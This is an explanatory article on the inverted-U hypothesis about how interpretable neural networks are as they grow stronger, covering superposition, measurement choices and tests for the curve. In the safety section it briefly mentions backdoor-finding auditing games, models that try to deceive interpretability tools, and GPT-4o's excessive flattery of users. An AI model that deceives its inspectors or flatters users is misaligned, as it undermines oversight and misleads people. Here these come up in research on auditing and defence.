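# The inverted-U hypothesis: are neural networks hardest to understand when weak and when superhuman?

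## The conjecture and where it came from

The inverted-U hypothesis is a conjecture about how a neural network becomes easier or harder for people to understand as it gets better at its task. Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the insides of such networks, sketched it for a talk in about 2017. In his sketch, the simplest models are transparent, but somewhat stronger ones are hard to understand because their concepts are muddled. Models near human ability are easier to understand because their concepts are clean. Models well beyond human ability are hard to understand again because their concepts, though still clean, are foreign to people.

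Olah is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and earlier led interpretability research at OpenAI. On his website he describes his work as reverse engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that for decades most experts thought this impossible and regarded networks as "black boxes". He counts Olah among the first to attempt a systematic programme to understand them. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) published the first detailed write-up of the conjecture in November 2019. His forum post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, set out Olah's thinking and reproduced the graph.

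### What there is to understand

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The function runs in stages, or layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit does one small calculation. It multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

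a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are its weights, b is the constant, and f might, for instance, replace every negative total with zero. The result a is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's final outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides along the way what any particular unit should respond to. An engineer can therefore look up every number in a trained network and repeat every calculation, and still have no idea what the calculations are for.

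A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the colour red and a left-facing curve as examples. The paper notes that it would be convenient if each unit of an image classifier fired for only one feature, but units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The paper uses small artificial networks to trace this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. A feature in superposition has no unit of its own and corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many units.

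To separate such overlapping features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that takes the activations x of one layer and rebuilds them as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction, and m is usually much larger than the number of units in the layer. Training pushes nearly all the coefficients c to zero on any given input, so only a few directions account for each activation pattern. Researchers hope each direction will then match a single feature that a person can name.

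A circuit is a group of connected features or components that carry out an identifiable computation. Hubinger mentions one that Olah's team at OpenAI had found in many image networks. Some parts of the network detect dogs that face left, others detect dogs that face right, and a later part combines the two to recognise a dog facing either way.

### The curve, region by region

Olah's graph shows the strength of the model on the horizontal axis and how well people can understand it on the vertical axis. The curve is about the model's abstractions, or concepts, which are the categories and quantities it uses to summarise its inputs.

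Models like linear regression are at the far left. Suppose one such model predicts the price of a house as b₀ + b₁ × area + b₂ × age. The coefficient b₁ is the amount that one more square metre adds to the predicted price for houses of the same age. Someone who reads the three coefficients understands the whole model.

Adding a layer of units between input and output removes this simplicity. The effect of an extra square metre now depends on which units are active, which in turn depends on the age of the house, and no weight has a meaning on its own. Olah's more specific explanation for the drop, as Hubinger reports it, is that models in this middle range lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task requires, so they use confused ones that only roughly match the real concepts. For example, a small image network might have no room for a proper concept of a dog and instead identify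 dogs by some mixture of fur texture, brown patches and grass in the background. A researcher who searched it for a dog detector would not find one. This low stretch of the curve is called the valley of confused abstractions.

The curve then rises as models become more capable. Olah had found that more powerful models tend to have crisper concepts (his example compared the image classifier InceptionV1 with the older, weaker AlexNet), and he expected the improvement to continue until models reached roughly human performance. He conjectured that beyond that point concepts would stay crisp but would no longer be human ones.

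A confused concept is hard to understand because it is a heap of partial rules with no short, accurate description. An alien concept has such a description, but in terms that the reader has yet to learn. In the comments under Hubinger's post, a reader asked where on the graph to put AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played far better than any person. Olah, who called his answer wild speculation, supposed that the program had abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could grasp them with effort. He described the downward slope as consisting of abstractions that are extremely useful once absorbed but take more and more work to absorb. He had noticed a mild version of this in ordinary vision models, which had taught him a great deal about telling dogs apart. He did not say at what point, if any, the work would become too much for people.

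As models become more capable, our understanding of them falls, rises and falls again. The name "inverted U" describes only the rise and second fall, where understanding is poor for weak models, better near human level and poor again beyond it. Simple models such as linear regression lie outside the U.

### How seriously its author took it

Hubinger warned at the start of his post that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views, though it came out of long exchanges between them. Olah replied below the post that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views", and gave much of the credit for the ideas to colleagues and to a wider circle around *Distill*, the online journal he had co-founded. He was endorsing a long post about the uses of interpretability, in which the graph takes up a few paragraphs.

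A December 2022 forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, drew renewed attention to the graph. It describes a conversation with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who thought the graph was wrong for language models because very small ones had turned out to be fairly easy to interpret. The author replied that the graph already allows for easily interpreted small models at its far left. The graph can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify where the simple region ends and the valley begins.

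Olah joined this discussion early in 2023, around the time he was also answering readers of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which appeared on 5 January. He wrote that people should not take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and had not been confident in it even then. He still saw some trend, in some cases, for models to become harder to understand and then easier, though he described his observations as qualitative and unsystematic. He now listed several possible causes besides confused concepts, including overfitting and superposition.

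His example models range from a handwritten-digit classifier with no hidden layers to InceptionV1, and they illustrate the first fall and the rise that follows. He offered no observations of the second fall, so he gave the superhuman end of the curve much weaker support than the rest.

### Interpretation as reverse compilation

The graph is based on a view of what it means to understand a network. A compiler translates code that programmers can read into machine instructions that hardly anyone can. In Hubinger's account, Olah sees interpretability as the reverse of this process. The trained weights correspond to the machine instructions, and the interpreter tries to turn them back into code that a person can follow. That code might be gigantic, and Hubinger compares it to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines. But it would be faithful to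 the network, and people willing to do the work could understand it, if necessary by inspecting every neuron. Olah contrasted this aim with much other interpretability work, which tried only to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Hubinger's post, doubted that "faithful" could mean anything precise here, since networks compute with continuous quantities and ordinary code is discrete. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, replied that the readable version could be called faithful if it can replace the original network without losing accuracy. This definition allows rounding weights and deleting those that make no difference, but it rules out simplified stand-ins. Goh conceded that the resulting code would be numerical, but said that people already understand many numerical algorithms.

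The plan fails if nobody can read the individual pieces of the code, though long code is manageable because one can read it a piece at a time. Many variables in code recovered from a network with confused concepts would have no sensible name, while those from a network with alien concepts would each have an exact meaning that the reader must first learn. The graph appears just after the compiler in Hubinger's post because the plan's feasibility depends on how the difficulty of reading a model changes as models grow stronger.

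Olah himself later used the Linux comparison to convey how hard the work is, writing in another comment that understanding even a small network is probably comparable to reverse engineering a compiled Linux kernel while knowing nothing about operating systems. The plan was still far from complete in July 2025. By then researchers could draw attribution graphs, which trace why a model behaved as it did on one specific input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that getting from these graphs to a general account of the model's behaviour would require dealing with interference weights, which are connections that arise because features overlap and that obscure the useful ones.

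### What was meant to follow for safety

Olah wanted readable networks mainly for auditing. Before releasing a system, its developers could look inside to check that it had learned what they intended, and discard it if it had not. His team practised this as a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger also lists more speculative uses. Trainers might reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer, or people might build a "microscope AI", a model that takes no actions in the world and exists only to be studied, so that they can learn what it has learned.

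All of these uses require that the tools still work on systems powerful enough to be dangerous. If understanding simply declined as models improved, they would fail just when they started to matter. The curve gives a more hopeful forecast. Hubinger drew the inference himself: if something like the graph is right, interpretability should stay useful up to and including artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities across the board, though perhaps not very far beyond it. (He also suspected that the final descent might disappear if the person inspecting the model had AI assistance.)

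How useful the readable region is depends on how fast capabilities grow. If they grow gradually, developers will have a good while to study systems near the top of the curve and can use what they learn to prepare for stronger ones. If capabilities jump, a project could go from a confused model to an alien one with little or no time in between, and the readable region would be of little practical use.

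If the curve is right, early failures to understand weak models are poor evidence about the prospects of interpretability, because the better models that come after them are easier to understand. Olah's own experience fits this, since he counted attempts to visualise really small networks among the dead ends of his first three or so years. He thought it reasonable to make the common objection that success with vision models might not carry over to systems that plan, use language or are simply much larger. But he replied that in 2013 many people had believed vision models were impossible to understand too.

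Other readers of the post accepted the shape of the curve for the sake of argument but still doubted the conclusion. Hubinger had made an exception for models that actively try to deceive the tools, which covers some of the cases that worry safety researchers most. Ben Pace, another commenter, pointed out that a program can be readable without being secure, and that securing a codebase someone else wrote without security in mind is typically very hard.

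Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, questioned whether clear concepts would make a network readable. He observed that people have concepts that others easily understand, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. A network near human level could likewise be full of familiar concepts and remain opaque to anyone who has only its weights and activations. In that case, interpretability might peak exactly where Olah drew it but still be too low for an audit to rely on.

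## What the two axes of the curve measure

Olah's graph has no units on either axis, so anyone who wants to test it has to choose a measure of strength and a measure of interpretability. Different choices can give the same models differently shaped curves. Whether interpretability peaks too low for an audit also depends on what the curve's height measures.

### Measuring strength

Strength is how well a model performs its tasks. Researchers often use the parameter count (the number of adjustable weights) instead because it is easy to look up. It is a loose guide, and models with similar counts can differ widely in how much computation was used to train them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compares Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, with open models of about the same size. The other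 models were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling-8B came within about 10% of their average benchmark score.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training material. For a language model reading N tokens (words or fragments of words), it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The figure is an average over everything in the text, so a model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at common phrases while its arithmetic stays as poor as before.

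Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, is closer to what people mean by strength, but it can only compare models on the same test. Olah's examples range from classifiers of handwritten digits to networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories, and accuracy can't rank one kind against the other. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once several score near 100%. Those models then cluster at the right-hand edge of the graph, where the second fall should appear.

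The choice among these measures matters only if they rank the models' strength differently. If two measures give the same order, switching between them stretches or squeezes the curve horizontally but doesn't remove a hump. Suppose models A, B and C have interpretability scores of 3, 5 and 4. If A is the weakest and C the strongest, the scores rise and then fall as strength increases. If another measure ranks A weakest and B strongest, the same scores only rise.

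Olah placed the second bend at about human performance, which suggests measuring strength against people, but a single model can be better than people at one task and worse at another. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that a model 1% of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, predicts the next token better than people do. They also cite 2023 research in which leading models that handled both images and text struggled with tasks a four-year-old could easily master, such as learning what new objects do from simple lights and shapes. People cannot predict a protein's structure from its sequence at all, so that task has no human level to compare with.

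Current systems are still uneven across tasks, so "human level" is a different point for each one. The curve might therefore hold for each task separately. Within one model, the mechanisms for predicting common phrases could already be alien while those for reasoning about objects are still confused. Averaging over many such tasks would produce a low, broad curve, because the individual curves peak at different model strengths. Matching human performance also doesn't guarantee that a model uses human concepts. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape.

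### Five meanings of interpretability

The vertical axis, interpretability, is harder to define. It could mean how easily people can name a model's individual features, what share of its behaviour they can explain, how much they can explain in total, how much work that takes, or whether the explanation can support a claim that the model is safe.

Nameability is the easiest of these to measure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a language model in which most of a layer's units are inactive at any moment, scores nameability automatically. For each of 100 randomly chosen units, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads the passages that activate the unit most strongly and writes a description. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new passages by whether they activate the unit, as half of them do. The score is the proportion it sorts correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

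A high score means that someone can tell when a unit will fire. They may still not know how the network computes that response or what later layers do with it. Filan illustrated this gap by comparison with neuroscientists, who struggle to recover even familiar concepts from a brain's wiring. In his review of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he applied the point to Olah's main evidence. He wrote that stronger image classifiers do seem to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how the network builds them. He added that a wide enough search for the image that most excites a unit finds bizarre, unrecognizable pictures, which he took as a sign that people do not really know what the units represent. Olah's team had by then worked out some of the mechanisms by inspecting weights and neurons by hand, but Filan did not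 expect that to scale. If he is right, nameability can rise along Olah's curve while recovery from the weights stays difficult throughout.

The share of behaviour explained and the total amount explained can move in opposite directions. The numbers in this table are invented, on the assumption that researchers can count a model's separate abilities and have explained some of them.

| Model | Abilities | Explained | Share explained | Not explained |
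|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| Medium | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Large | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 850 |

The share falls from 90% to 20% to 15%, while the total rises from 9 to 20 to 150. The total is the share multiplied by the number of abilities, so it rises whenever the number of abilities grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks by. Between the small and the medium model, the number of abilities grows tenfold and the share shrinks by a factor of 4.5, so the total slightly more than doubles.

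A commenter on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* proposed using the total to make Olah's curve fit language models. People may understand nearly everything a tiny model does, but it does very little, so the total amount of ability they understand could still have a valley and then a peak further along the curve. The total has no peak in the invented numbers, but adding a fourth model with 10,000 abilities, of which researchers can explain 100, would create one. The share would keep falling, to 1%.

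Nobody can count a real model's abilities so neatly, but something similar happens with neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through independently trained models and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons, one in each model, that were each other's closest match. In language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and in vision models of up to 5 billion, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share drops to 40% of what it was. In larger models, each Rosetta neuron also came closer to responding to only one thing, which made it easier to name, while the other neurons, a growing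 share of the total, still responded to a mix of things. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and showed no trend. The count measures what models have in common, though, and people may not understand every neuron that two models share.

Effort best fits Olah's account of the superhuman end, where he expected abstractions to take more and more work to absorb. On that account, nameability might recover completely once someone had done that work, and only a graph of effort would show the decline. Models well below the frontier already take considerable effort to understand. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott give an example in their essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that handled one kind of task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter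 model. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, which suggested that other parts of the model were involved too.

A safety claim requires a different standard because it usually covers everything a model might do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. The last column of the table matters most under the first part of this definition. Someone who has explained 150 of the large model's abilities knows more than someone who has explained 9 of the small model's, but still has 850 unexplained abilities that could involve a dangerous mechanism. The second part is less demanding, since an engineer might find and remove one bad mechanism without understanding the rest.

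So far, progress on the other measures has not carried over well to safety. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who defends the field, admitted in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that he still had no safety success story to cite. His example was the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it in the model's behaviour and fixed it with further training and new instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible for it.

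### Better models and better tools

Over the years both models and the tools for studying them have improved, so a plot of published results by date mixes the two. Interpretability depends on at least the strength of the model s, the tools t and the hours of human work h:

I = f(s, t, h).

Olah's curve shows how I changes with s when the other two variables are held fixed. Hubinger suspects that an AI-assisted inspector might not see the curve's final descent. This is a claim about t, that the tools could improve quickly enough to cancel the effect of stranger concepts.

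An early experiment in automated explanation contains a clear example of each effect. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write explanations of all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. OpenAI reported that more capable models wrote explanations with higher average scores. The neurons were the same, so this gain came from the tool used to explain them. Scores also improved when the researchers changed the models being explained, by training them with different activation functions (the f in the formula for a single unit).

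Holding the tool fixed can also bias the comparison. A sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 10,000 directions might capture most features of a small model but miss most of those in a large one. Interpretability would then appear to fall with strength only because the dictionary was too small. A fair comparison probably has to let the tool grow with the model by a rule that researchers fix in advance, and report how the results depend on that rule.

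The scores also depend on how they are measured. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from sparse autoencoders on two language models in four ways. They varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of those explanations. Together these choices caused more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did, on every measure and for both models. In the worst cases, the ten or twenty best-scoring features under one random draw overlapped with those under another no more than chance would predict. Average scores were more stable. On the smaller model, one method's averages stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four quite different text collections, though another's ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. A plot of average scores against model strength could therefore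 be informative if a single team ran the same procedure on every model, but combining scores from different papers is much riskier.

### The rival shapes

The case for steady decline is that stronger models are more complicated, while people's capacity to follow explanations is fixed. Hendrycks and Hiscott treat an explanation as a compressed version of the model. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured what the model does, they argue, it should be possible to build a model orders of magnitude simpler, and the large one would be unnecessary. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules for spotting a pedestrian existed, the problem would have been solved ages ago. A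 summary can still capture a model's main tendencies, but it leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those cases.

This is a strong argument against an explanation that is both short and complete. Olah never promised one, since he thought the readable version of a network might be as long as the Linux kernel. A weak model might need a longer explanation than a strong one, relative to what it does, because its concepts are confused. The argument does support the view that a fixed amount of human effort explains a smaller share of a model as models get stronger, and it supports pessimism about safety claims that depend on the rare cases.

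Potts discusses the general form of this objection, that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless to people. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists seem undaunted. This also weakens Filan's analogy a little, because neuroscientists don't have anything close to a complete list of a brain's connection strengths. But complete access only helps people find an explanation. It doesn't shorten it. Potts grants that current methods might not deliver and treats the objection as a reason to look for better ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to biology but draw the opposite lesson, because nobody studies an organism by starting from subatomic particles. They recommend working with patterns of activity across many units, which they think people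 can already find and adjust in large models. The decline they foresee is in explanations built up from neurons and circuits.

A second possibility is that strength and interpretability are unrelated. Average interpretability scores would then be about the same for models of very different ability, as they were in some experiments with human participants on vision models.

Madsen and colleagues instead report a steady rise in interpretability. Their models pass predictions through a layer of concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000 that people can understand, and are trained both to predict well and to use that layer. As training computation grew a thousandfold, the models identified the concepts in a text more accurately, kept known concepts more separate from the rest, and sent more of each prediction through the concept layer. The results come from a company testing its own product,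 on measures close to what it trained the models to do. They suggest that people can build models that become more interpretable as they grow, at least up to eight billion parameters, but conventionally trained models may behave quite differently.

If architecture matters most, there is no single curve to draw. *Sparse Transformer* has the clearest numbers. Its sparse model scored 0.866 on the nameability test, while an ordinary dense model with the same loss on held-out text scored 0.605, a difference of 0.26. Among the dense models, the narrowest scored 0.565 and one 32 times as wide scored 0.667, a difference of 0.10. These figures are rough, with only 100 units per model, but the gap between the designs is far larger than the uncertainty. Nanda's contrast between tiny language models, which are fairly easy to read, and tiny image models, which are hard, also hints that difficulty doesn't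 depend on strength alone.

| Shape | From weak to near-human | From near-human to superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's inverted U | Rises | Falls |
| Steady decline | Falls | Falls |
| No relation | Level | Level |
| Steady rise | Rises | Rises |
| Dependence on architecture | Differs between designs | Differs between designs |

### Testing for an inverted U

The usual way to look for a hump in data is to fit a quadratic,

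y = a + bx + cx²,

and check whether c is significantly negative, that is, further below zero than chance would easily explain. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, showed that this can go badly wrong. The function y = log(x) rises forever, ever more slowly. A quadratic can copy the flattening, but it cannot stay flat, so it has to turn down further along. In some realistic conditions the method found a U shape in data of this kind every time.

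Simonsohn later gave an example in *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), which re-examined a published survey that had concluded that people are most creative at moderate levels of AI use. He found that 38% of the answers lay between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale of AI use, and fewer than 10% between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the many light users, and fitting that rise made the quadratic curve bend downwards at the high end. When he removed the light users, the downturn vanished, although all the data from heavy users remained.

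Interpretability data probably have the same weakness. Researchers can study dozens of small open models but have access to very few of the strongest, so the bend at the superhuman end of a fitted quadratic could come entirely from the data on weak models. A nameability score also cannot exceed 1, so it would have to flatten near that limit even if interpretability rose steadily, and a quadratic fitted to those scores would tend to show a decline.

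Simonsohn's alternative, published in full as *Two Lines* (2018), fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The data count as an inverted U only if the first line rises significantly and the second falls significantly. The two lines need not meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. An algorithm that Simonsohn calls Robin Hood places the break between them so as to strengthen the weaker line, which weakens the stronger one. After a reader found that the test gave false positives about 20% of the time when one side was noisier than the other, he switched to standard errors that allow for unequal noise. The test found no significant U shape in the creativity survey (p = 0.81).

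To apply the test to Olah's curve, researchers would have to leave out linear regression and other very simple models, which lie outside the U. They would need to decide where the simple region ends before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could choose a boundary that produces a hump. They would also need enough models that outperform humans on the task to estimate a slope in that range, since without those models the inverted U and the steady rise predict the same data.

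## Why a weak model's concepts might be confused

Olah had one cause in mind when he drew the valley of confused abstractions, but in a 2023 discussion under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* he listed several. Weak models may be unable to express the right concepts, may rely heavily on superposition, or may overfit, memorising training examples instead of learning anything general. These causes may also reinforce one another, and the pattern may be limited to vision models, or to the ones he had studied. He suspected a mix of quite a few of these explanations. They lead to different predictions about what happens as a model grows, and only some of them make greater strength the reason a model becomes easier to understand.

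### Modelling limits

In Olah's original account, the mixture of poor rules that a weak model falls back on is much more complicated than the concept it replaces. It may seem odd that a worse model should need a longer description, but a small example from geometry shows how this happens. Suppose the task is to tell whether a point (x, y) lies inside a circle of radius 1. One rule is enough:

x² + y² ≤ 1.

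Now suppose that the model can only check which side of a straight line a point is on. It can fence the circle in with eight lines that each touch it, spaced 45° apart. Each line is a rule of the form

x cos θ + y sin θ ≤ 1,

with θ = 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and the model accepts a point that passes all eight. The fence is a regular octagon with an area of 8 tan 22.5° ≈ 3.314, while the circle's area is π ≈ 3.142. The model needs eight rules where one would do, and it still covers about 5.5% too much area.

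| Straight lines | Excess area |
|---|---|
| 4 | 27.3% |
| 8 | 5.5% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of lines cuts the error to about a quarter or less, but it also doubles the length of the description, so a somewhat stronger model of the same kind is harder to read. The model becomes easier to read only when it can compute x² and y², because one rule then replaces thirty-two. A network would probably need an extra layer for this, which could add up squares computed by the previous layer. More units in the same layer might just add more lines.

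So modelling limits can explain both the fall into the valley and the rise out of it. The description gets longer while the model patches its poor rules, then shorter once the model is large enough to learn the right concept. Different concepts require different sizes, so the model as a whole would leave the valley gradually. On this account, the rise is a consequence of strength, because the same change makes the model both more accurate and simpler to describe.

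The octagon is so regular that a reader would probably guess the circle behind it. But nothing in training forces the lines to be spaced so evenly, and nobody can picture the shape when there are thousands of inputs instead of two. The post that reopened the discussion gives a possible example from language. Its author guessed that GPT-2 was too small to learn that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, and that a bigger model would have a single concept for both, but added that GPT-2 might have learned this after all.

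A model may also fail to learn a concept that it is able to express. If a few crude rules already give a low loss on the training data, training puts little pressure on a network of any size to replace them.

### How superposition works

A model in superposition can look confused even when its concepts are clean. Elhage and colleagues studied this in toy networks for which they had invented the features themselves, so they knew what there was to find. The input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero. The network squeezes it into m numbers and then tries to recover the original list:

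h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, one for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The entries of WᵀW measure how much these directions overlap, which determines how much one feature leaks into the output for another.

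With five features and two dimensions, and each feature active 5% of the time, the network arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if each has length 1 they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. When only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the five outputs before adding the constants are

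1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

ReLU sets the negative values to zero. A negative constant can remove the two false readings of 0.31, and slightly longer directions can make up for what the constant subtracts from the true feature. For example, a squared length of 1.45 and a constant of −0.45 give exactly the right outputs, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The trained networks did use slightly negative constants and longer directions in this way.

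The trick fails when two features are on together. If the first and third are both on at strength 1, their directions partly cancel, and the constant removes what remains of each. Both also add to the output for the second feature, because its direction lies between theirs. With the same numbers the outputs are 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0, so the only feature with a nonzero output is one that was absent from the input.

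The trade-off is worthwhile if this rarely happens. When each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only 2.3% of inputs. At 50%, that would happen in 81% of inputs, and the network would do better to keep only two features. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active, and language has many of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. Olah thought that features in language models were typically much sparser than those in vision models, and that superposition was the main reason language models are hard to interpret.

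The individual units of the pentagon network are confusing to inspect, even though each of its five features is clean. If the first feature points along the first unit, for example, that unit goes up for three of the features and down for the other two. A valley in interpretability with this cause would exist only for people who read individual units, and a tool that recovered the five feature directions, as sparse autoencoders are meant to do, would remove it. No tool can do the same for the octagon model, because it contains no circle to recover.

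The toy network can also learn a confused concept. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, worked out the exact loss, leaving out the constants, for two features in one dimension. When both features matter and both are often active, the loss is lowest if the network stores them in the same direction with a weight of about 1/√2 each. The network then keeps only their sum. If the first feature is on at strength 1 and the second is off, it outputs one half for both. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. This is the kind of confusion Olah had in mind, because it comes from a lack of room. With a second dimension, the network could store the two features separately.

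### Whether growth reduces superposition

A layer's crowding depends on the ratio of stored features to dimensions, which is 5/2 = 2.5 in the pentagon. Doubling the dimensions to four halves the ratio to 1.25 if the layer still stores five features, but the ratio stays at 2.5 if the layer now stores ten. Growth reduces crowding only if the number of dimensions rises faster than the number of features worth storing.

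In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network many more features than dimensions, all equally important and equally sparse. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features it learned. They left open whether superposition in real models would disappear with scale, stay at a constant fraction, or increase.

A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a ceiling. If each feature is active a fraction d of the time, the number of features that m dimensions can hold is at most about

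m / (d log(1/d)),

up to a constant factor. For a given d the ceiling is proportional to the width, so crowding can't increase without limit. But rarer features raise it. Going from features that are active 1% of the time to ones that are active 0.1% of the time lifts the ceiling per dimension almost sevenfold. A larger model that goes on to learn rarer and rarer things could therefore be more crowded than a small one.

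In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same toy network across a wide range of widths. They gave it 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. At small widths the network stored some features and dropped the others, even though all were equally important. It stored more as the width increased, until at a critical width it stored them all. The number of stored features per dimension was always above 1 and peaked near the critical width. Beyond that width, the same 10,000 features were spread over more dimensions, so there would be 10 features per dimension at a width of 1,000 and only 2 at a width of 5,000.

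This nearly reproduces the valley. As the toy network gets wider and more accurate, it becomes more crowded and then less so, and its units should be hardest to interpret at intermediate widths. But this pattern depends on the set of features staying fixed. The critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features active at once and n is the total number. (With the experiment's numbers, this is about 265, which is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.) If a stronger model also represents more features of each sentence, E and n increase with strength, and so does the critical width. It increases further when some features are much more common than others, as they surely are in language.

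Nobody knows the full list of features in a real language model, but its vocabulary can serve as a stand-in. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated each token as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlap in the last weight matrix of four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vocabularies run to more than fifty thousand tokens, while the models have at most a few thousand dimensions. All of them were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap nonetheless fell roughly as 1/m, as geometry would suggest. For N directions in m dimensions it can't be lower than

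(N − m) / (m(N − 1)).

The pentagon meets this limit exactly, at 3/8 = 0.375. For 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00023 in 4,000, which correspond to typical overlaps of about 0.03 and 0.015.

Wider models hold the same features further apart, but still in superposition. This should make each feature's direction less noisy, because the noise grows with the number of other active features and shrinks with width. Individual units don't become much easier to interpret, since each still helps store many tokens. The measurements also cover only a fixed vocabulary, not the more abstract features in the middle of a network, which probably become more numerous as the model gets stronger.

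Two other points in the same paper count against the idea that stronger models have less superposition. Among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss, and Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. If that works, the stronger of two equally wide models would be the one with more superposition. They also observe that developers seem to have scaled models from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters mainly by adding depth. Such models get stronger without gaining much of the width that would reduce the overlap between their features.

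### Overfitting

A model that has memorised its training examples may have no general concepts to find. Henighan and colleagues trained the toy network on limited sets of examples to see what it would store. The data had 10,000 features, each active with a probability of one in a thousand, so a typical example had about ten active features. The network had only two dimensions to represent the features.

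With few training examples, the directions of the features formed a messy scatter, but the network's representations of the examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The researchers summarized overfitting as storing data points in superposition instead of features. With many examples, the network arranged five of the features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest, as Elhage and colleagues had seen before. At training set sizes in between, the arrangement was hard to interpret in terms of either features or examples, and the loss on new examples rose before falling again.

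A memorising network is therefore simple once one knows what to look for, but a researcher who expects general features will see no pattern. The explanation of such a network is a list of examples, which does not show what the network will do with a new one.

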